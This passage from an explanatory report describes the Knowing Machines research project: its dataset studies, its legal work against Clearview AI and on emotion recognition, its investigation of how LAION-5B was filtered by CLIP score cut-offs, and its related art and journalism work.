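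The two studies differ more in what they recommend. Orr and Crawford mostly advise dataset makers, although they also want dataset work to become a proper profession. Zhao and colleagues ask funders, conferences and lawmakers for money to maintain datasets, minimum pay for data workers and accessible legal guidance. Their approach fits the evidence from both studies better. Gould's team, for example, already knew that it needed more women, but adding them required money that another guideline wouldn't have provided.

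Getting guidelines to people is also difficult. One of the 30 couldn't remember seeing any on collecting fair data. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is partly because such advice often appears outside the conferences that machine learning researchers follow. That is a problem for Ciston's guide, which was available mainly on the project's own website for its first two years. *Building Better Datasets* had a better chance of reaching them because it appeared in a machine learning journal.

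### Ananny's work on journalism and the students' later research

Ananny's own strand of the project, which Knowing Machines calls "Synthetic Media Media", examines how journalists define, prepare for and respond to generative AI. The methods include tracing datasets, analyzing policies, studying controversies over newsrooms' use of AI, and interviewing journalists, their lawyers and product managers. Ananny works on it with Jake Karr, from the project's NYU side. In Knowing Machines' *Making Sense of the Synthetic Press*, a summary of a then-unpublished article, they ask what kind of news comes from a "synthetic press", one that uses machine learning to produce its words and pictures and to organize its work. They are especially interested in whether such a press can stay independent and serve the public.

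The pair later turned to organized labor in *How Media Unions Stabilize Technological Hype* (Ananny and Karr, 2025), which traced how journalists' unions talk about generative AI. The article has the same authors and subject as the project's study, so it very probably grew out of it. Ananny also pursued the topic in *Recursive Press Freedom as the Capacity to Control and Learn from Mistakes*, a May 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that tied the freedom of the press to its ability to handle its own errors. CJR, a magazine about journalism, lists him as codirector of a USC initiative on AI for media and storytelling. Matt Pearce, a former president of a media union, helps lead the initiative's working group on "synthetic journalism".

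It is similarly hard to tell which of the students' later work belongs to the project. Orr's 2025 CV lists a research assistantship at Knowing Machines since 2022 and an essay on C4 for the project's website. It also lists a 2024 conference paper with Kang, *AI as a sport*, on the competitive culture of benchmarks, and a 2025 article, *Ghosts in the data*, on what data leaves out. Both fit the project's interests, but the CV doesn't link either one to the project. Orr has also co-written articles on how funders influence digital rights nonprofits. Sridharan later discussed birds and data with the artist Jer Thorp on the podcast.

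Orr expected to finish the doctorate in 2026. There is no sign yet of a 2026 publication by the USC group under the project's name. The 2025 release that clearly carries the name is the preprint of Ciston's guide, which dates from 2023.

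## The NYU law centre, the journalists and the artists

Knowing Machines does its legal work at NYU, along with much of its work for people outside universities. Schultz works there with Michael Weinberg, Jake Karr and Melodi Dincer, who joined as a legal fellow. The Engelberg Center also gave a fellowship to Christo Buschek, who builds the project's data tools, and it publishes the podcast.

Tamar Avishai, an audio producer, hosts the podcast, which lets members explain their work without academic prose. Crawford's account of IBM's search for conversational text comes from it. But Avishai belongs to the project, and her role is to help the members explain themselves, not to test their claims. In Engelberg Center Live!'s *9 Ways to See a Dataset*, she hopes listeners will come to like the datasets as much as the team does.

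The clearest record of the lawyers' work is *Knowing Legal Machines* (2023), a Knowing Machines collection of ten pieces that includes a court brief, comments to government agencies and an explainer on generative AI. As at USC, a junior member did much of the writing. Dincer wrote or co-wrote seven of the pieces, Schultz five, Karr three and Weinberg one.

### The brief against Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells facial recognition to the police. It copied billions of photographs from Facebook, Venmo and other sites without asking the people in them. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the app returns other pictures of that person with links to where they appeared.

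Steven Renderos sued Clearview in California, along with other activists and community groups. In June 2022, the company asked the court to dismiss the case under the state's anti-SLAPP law, which protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them. A judge first decides whether the lawsuit attacks protected speech on a public issue. If it does, the plaintiffs must show that their claim has at least minimal merit. Clearview argued that identifying possible criminals for the police was protected speech.

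That September, *Amici Curiae Brief of Science, Legal, and Technology Scholars* (Schultz and Dincer, 2022) gave the court reasons to let the case continue. People who aren't parties to a case file an amicus brief to inform the judge. NYU's Technology Law and Policy Clinic represented the brief's 24 signatories, who included Crawford, Ananny and Edward Kang.

The brief relied on the right of publicity, which lets people object when someone else exploits their identity. In California, they have to show that the other party used their identity without their consent, gained an advantage from it and injured them. Schultz and Dincer traced the right to the 1890s, when portrait photographers sold pictures of ordinary customers to advertisers. Courts later applied it to baseball cards, robots and video game characters, so Schultz and Dincer saw nothing strange in applying it to a face database.

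The difficult part was showing that Clearview "uses" a face that no customer may ever see. Its software turns each photograph into a facial vector, a set of numbers representing the face, and compares it with the vector of the officer's picture. Schultz and Dincer argued that Clearview uses a face when it stores the photograph, when it trains the software on it and when it shows a match. They added that every search uses every face in the database, because the software has to rule out the others. In its June motion, Clearview had argued that most of this happened in a "black box" where no human saw it. Schultz and Dincer answered that what mattered was the company's profit. They also found it odd that Clearview called its app a contribution to public debate while keeping its workings secret.

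Judge Evelio Grillo let the case continue. In the Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re: Ruling on Submitted Matter* (November 18, 2022), Grillo compared Clearview's product to the cars and uniforms that companies sell to the police. Crime is a public issue, but that doesn't make every sale to a police department part of public debate. Grillo saw nothing unlawful in scraping photographs in itself, and thought the claims were mainly about analyzing the faces and keeping the resulting database.

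The brief probably didn't change the result. Grillo didn't cite it when analyzing the publicity claim, but did cite a federal judge who had already let the same kind of claim against Clearview proceed. Schultz and Dincer had called another decision wrong, but Grillo found parts of it useful. Schultz developed the theory further in a law review article, *The Right of Publicity*, where it may have more influence than it had in this case.

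Clearview appealed. By November 2024, Dincer had moved to the Tech Justice Law Project and was counsel on its *Application to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2024), which again gave the court a history of the right of publicity. The appeal court ruled against Clearview on May 22, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law (2025), the justices found that the company's purpose was commercial and noted that it forbids customers to disclose its search results. Schultz and Dincer had made a similar point about secrecy, but so had Grillo.

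The opinion is unpublished, so other California courts generally can't treat it as precedent. Both courts allowed the activists to continue their suit, but neither decided whether Clearview had broken the law.

### The comment on emotion recognition

In August 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, asked the public about a possible rule on commercial surveillance. Knowing Machines responded on December 1, this time in its own name. In *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project to the Federal Trade Commission*, Dincer and Crawford asked the agency to ban or limit emotion recognition, software that supposedly detects people's feelings from their faces.

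They argued that such products depend on two assumptions without scientific support: that facial expressions correspond to a small, universal set of emotions, and that software can read those emotions accurately enough for commercial use. Some psychologists still defend versions of the first assumption, but it calls for caution because observers often failed to recognize the posed fear in Lyons's JAFFE pictures.

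Dincer and Crawford fitted their argument to the FTC's powers over deceptive and unfair business practices. They wrote that companies deceive customers by promising something their tools can't do, and that the tools are unfair because they harm people, especially people of color and people with disabilities, who can't easily avoid them and get nothing in return. An appendix collected companies' advertising as evidence, though Dincer and Crawford acknowledged it wasn't a comprehensive survey. Companies that sell emotion detectors are also a fairer target than the makers of JAFFE.

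The FTC never issued the rule. Its *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed it as "potential" that spring. In January 2026, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 no longer included the rule in the equivalent list. The agency doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but it has evidently stopped working on it.

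The FTC issued a policy statement on biometric information, such as data about faces, in May 2023. This was weaker than a rule, and nothing shows that the comment influenced it. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FTC announced that it was rescinding the policy statement because it discouraged innovation and went beyond existing law.

### Buschek, Thorp and see:set

Lawyers who want to argue about training data need a way to inspect it. In a comment to the US Copyright Office, Dincer, Schultz and Buschek recommended public funding for tools for inspecting such data and gave the project's own tools as an example.

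Buschek is a data journalist and programmer. He told the podcast that he keeps investigation apart from academic research, because an investigator takes an adversarial position and looks for contradictions and weak spots. Jer Thorp, his partner on the project's best-known investigation, is a data artist in New York and a keen user of iNaturalist, an app where people post photographs of living things and help each other identify them.

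Buschek designed see:set (also written SeeSet) for the project. It turns a dataset into galleries that a person can browse, as Crawford explained in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. Eight project members wrote the nine essays in that collection, including Thorp, who wrote two.

The best of them start from a small detail. Thorp noticed that iNaturalist counts humans as wildlife. It also accepts traces of an animal, such as a deer's bed of broken branches, as a sighting, so a gum wrapper counts as a sighting of a human. A program trained on the data also learns from these pictures of litter, although nobody set out to collect them.

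Schultz opened images from LAION-5B and asked whether each was copyrighted, who owned it and whether the law might allow someone to copy it anyway. Each image had to be assessed separately, which no court or company could do for all five billion. Researchers use ImageNet to compare models, but Luccioni found so many versions in circulation that two scores "on ImageNet" may not come from the same test.

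### How a cut-off made LAION-5B

Browsing works less well for claims about a whole dataset. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, an illustrated web story from March 2024, instead studied how the German nonprofit LAION had built LAION-5B. It had tried to do so with no human choosing the images:

1. LAION started with Common Crawl, another nonprofit's huge archive of web pages.
2. It looked for images with alt text, a description in the page's code that screen readers can read aloud to people who can't see the picture. Fewer than 40% of images on the web have one.
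3. It used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to score how well each text matched its image. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.
4. It kept pairs that scored above a cut-off of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language of the text.

In the last step, for example, a photograph of a garden center with a caption that scores 0.285 goes into the dataset if the cut-off is 0.28, and any image generator trained on the dataset can learn from it. The same photograph and caption would be left out if the cut-off were 0.29.

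Many pairs scored just above the cut-off. Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising it by 0.01 would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, or 16% of the dataset. Almost all the scores lie between the cut-off and 0.5, and if they were spread evenly over that range, the same step would remove only 4 or 5%.

LAION set the cut-off by training a model on samples of the data and testing it on benchmarks, including a version of ImageNet. So ImageNet, which Crawford and Paglen had criticized, influenced what went into its much larger successor. OpenAI trained CLIP on data it keeps secret, so nobody outside the company can trace CLIP's blind spots to their source. Buschek and Thorp call this layering "models on top of models", which explains their title.

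They overstate their case when they write that what the images contain "plays no role at all" in the selection. CLIP compares the image with the text, so the contents matter a good deal, but the score can't show whether a picture is legal, private or worth having. They also didn't train a model on the smaller dataset to see whether it would behave differently. The 16% shows how much of the collection depended on one setting, but the missing pairs might have resembled the ones that remained.

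The alt text is a problem too. Shop owners write it to attract search engines, and Pinterest users wrote it for their own posts. The presentation site SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with the words on each slide. These habits helped Pinterest supply about 2.5% of the pairs and the shopping platform Shopify 2.4%. CLIP gave its highest scores mostly to pictures of text whose alt text repeated the words in the picture. Buschek and Thorp reasonably conclude that the dataset reflects what people want search engines to find at least as much as what people see.

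Automatic sorting by language also went wrong. Google's language detector labeled 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, although most were in English or another language. Buschek and Thorp describe this as one caption for every 114 images, but they seem to have mixed up two figures. There are 114 such captions per Luxembourgish speaker, and about one for every 170 images.

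Human ratings did influence LAION-Aesthetics, a popular subset meant to contain attractive pictures. LAION trained a model to predict beauty from ratings by users of AI art forums and a photography contest site, among other data. A "handful of users" supplied most of the ratings in one of the collections. Midjourney, an image generator, then used 600 million of the high-scoring images to refine its output. A few hobbyists may therefore have had an outsized effect on how AI pictures look.

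Buschek and Thorp also say that looking at every image for one second would take 781 years as a full-time job. That is correct for 5.85 billion images and a viewer who works eight hours a day, five days a week, with no vacation. Crawford's essay gives 1,584 years because she allows ten seconds per image, rounds the dataset down to five billion images and assumes the viewer works day and night.

### Who did the investigation and what happened to LAION-5B

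*Models All The Way Down* is labeled as a Knowing Machines project and thanks Crawford and Weinberg. The work behind it also involved the magazine *Der Spiegel* and Paper Trail Media, a German investigative newsroom. Dataharvest, a European conference for investigative journalists, announced a 2024 talk by Buschek on their investigation of LAION-5B in collaboration with Knowing Machines. The visual web story doesn't mention either partner, so it is unclear who did which part. Most likely, the three shared the investigation and the story itself belongs to Knowing Machines.

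Within days, Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open data, used the investigation in *Seeing like an algorithm* (2024) to support its call for more dataset transparency under the EU's AI Act. The group already held that view, so the investigation mainly gave it a good example.

By then, LAION had taken LAION-5B offline. It did so in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. LAION was responding to that discovery, not to Buschek and Thorp's criticism of its method. It had always advised against using the dataset in finished products, and it said it was working on a fix. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links to suspected abuse images. The new version fixed the most urgent fault but still relied on CLIP scores. Old copies of the original also remained in circulation,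 the problem that the project's paper on zombie datasets had described.

Buschek and Thorp mistakenly end the story by saying that "in the meantime" LAION's developers had released CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs. Crawford's essay dates CommonPool to April 2023, eight months before LAION-5B went offline, so it can't have been a replacement. It also came from DataComp, a large research collaboration that included universities and companies, not just LAION. The broader point still holds, since CommonPool's makers also drew on Common Crawl and scored the pairs with CLIP.

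Buschek and Thorp credit LAION for publishing its data, which made their findings possible. Companies that keep their datasets secret avoid this kind of criticism.

### *Calculating Empires* and the artists' own work

The project's most celebrated work is *Calculating Empires*, a mural by Crawford and Vladan Joler that traces technology and power over five centuries. It premiered at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, which had also hosted *Training Humans*, and went to the KW Institute in Berlin in 2024. It won the European Commission's Grand Prize for Artistic Exploration that year and a Silver Lion at the Venice Architecture Biennale in 2025. Knowing Machines lists it first among its research and quotes a jury that praised it for raising the question of "how we got where we are today".

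The mural's place in the project is less clear. The Australian National University's biography of Crawford describes it as a new project by her and Joler, and mentions Knowing Machines separately. The pair had already made *Anatomy of an AI System*, a map of an Amazon Echo's life cycle that is now in the permanent collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York. *Calculating Empires* continues that partnership, so it is probably best seen as their own work, made within the project. It fits the "histories" in the mission statement, but shows little sign of drawing on the interviews, see:set or the legal filings.

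The link is weaker still for Annie Dorsen, a former member who directs theater partly scripted by algorithms, because the project lists none of her stage work among its outputs. Thorp's contribution is the clearest of any artist's, since his essays and the LAION investigation both carry the project's name.

### Los Angeles, New York or both sides of the Atlantic

Crawford's own biography places Knowing Machines at USC, Dataharvest places it at NYU, and the Australian National University calls it "transatlantic". Crawford and Ananny work at USC, and most of the student researchers studied there. But the project is based just as much at NYU. The Engelberg Center presents it as one of its own projects, the lawyers worked there, and Schultz was the investigator on the 2019 grant. Dataharvest had good reason to name NYU because it was announcing a talk by Buschek, whose fellowship was there.

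The project is "transatlantic" more in its people than in its institutions. Joler teaches in Serbia, Crawford has held a visiting chair in Paris, and the partners on LAION-5B were German, but neither of the project's two main homes is in Europe. Avishai describes the formal arrangement most precisely, crediting both the Engelberg Center and USC's Annenberg School in the introduction to the podcast.
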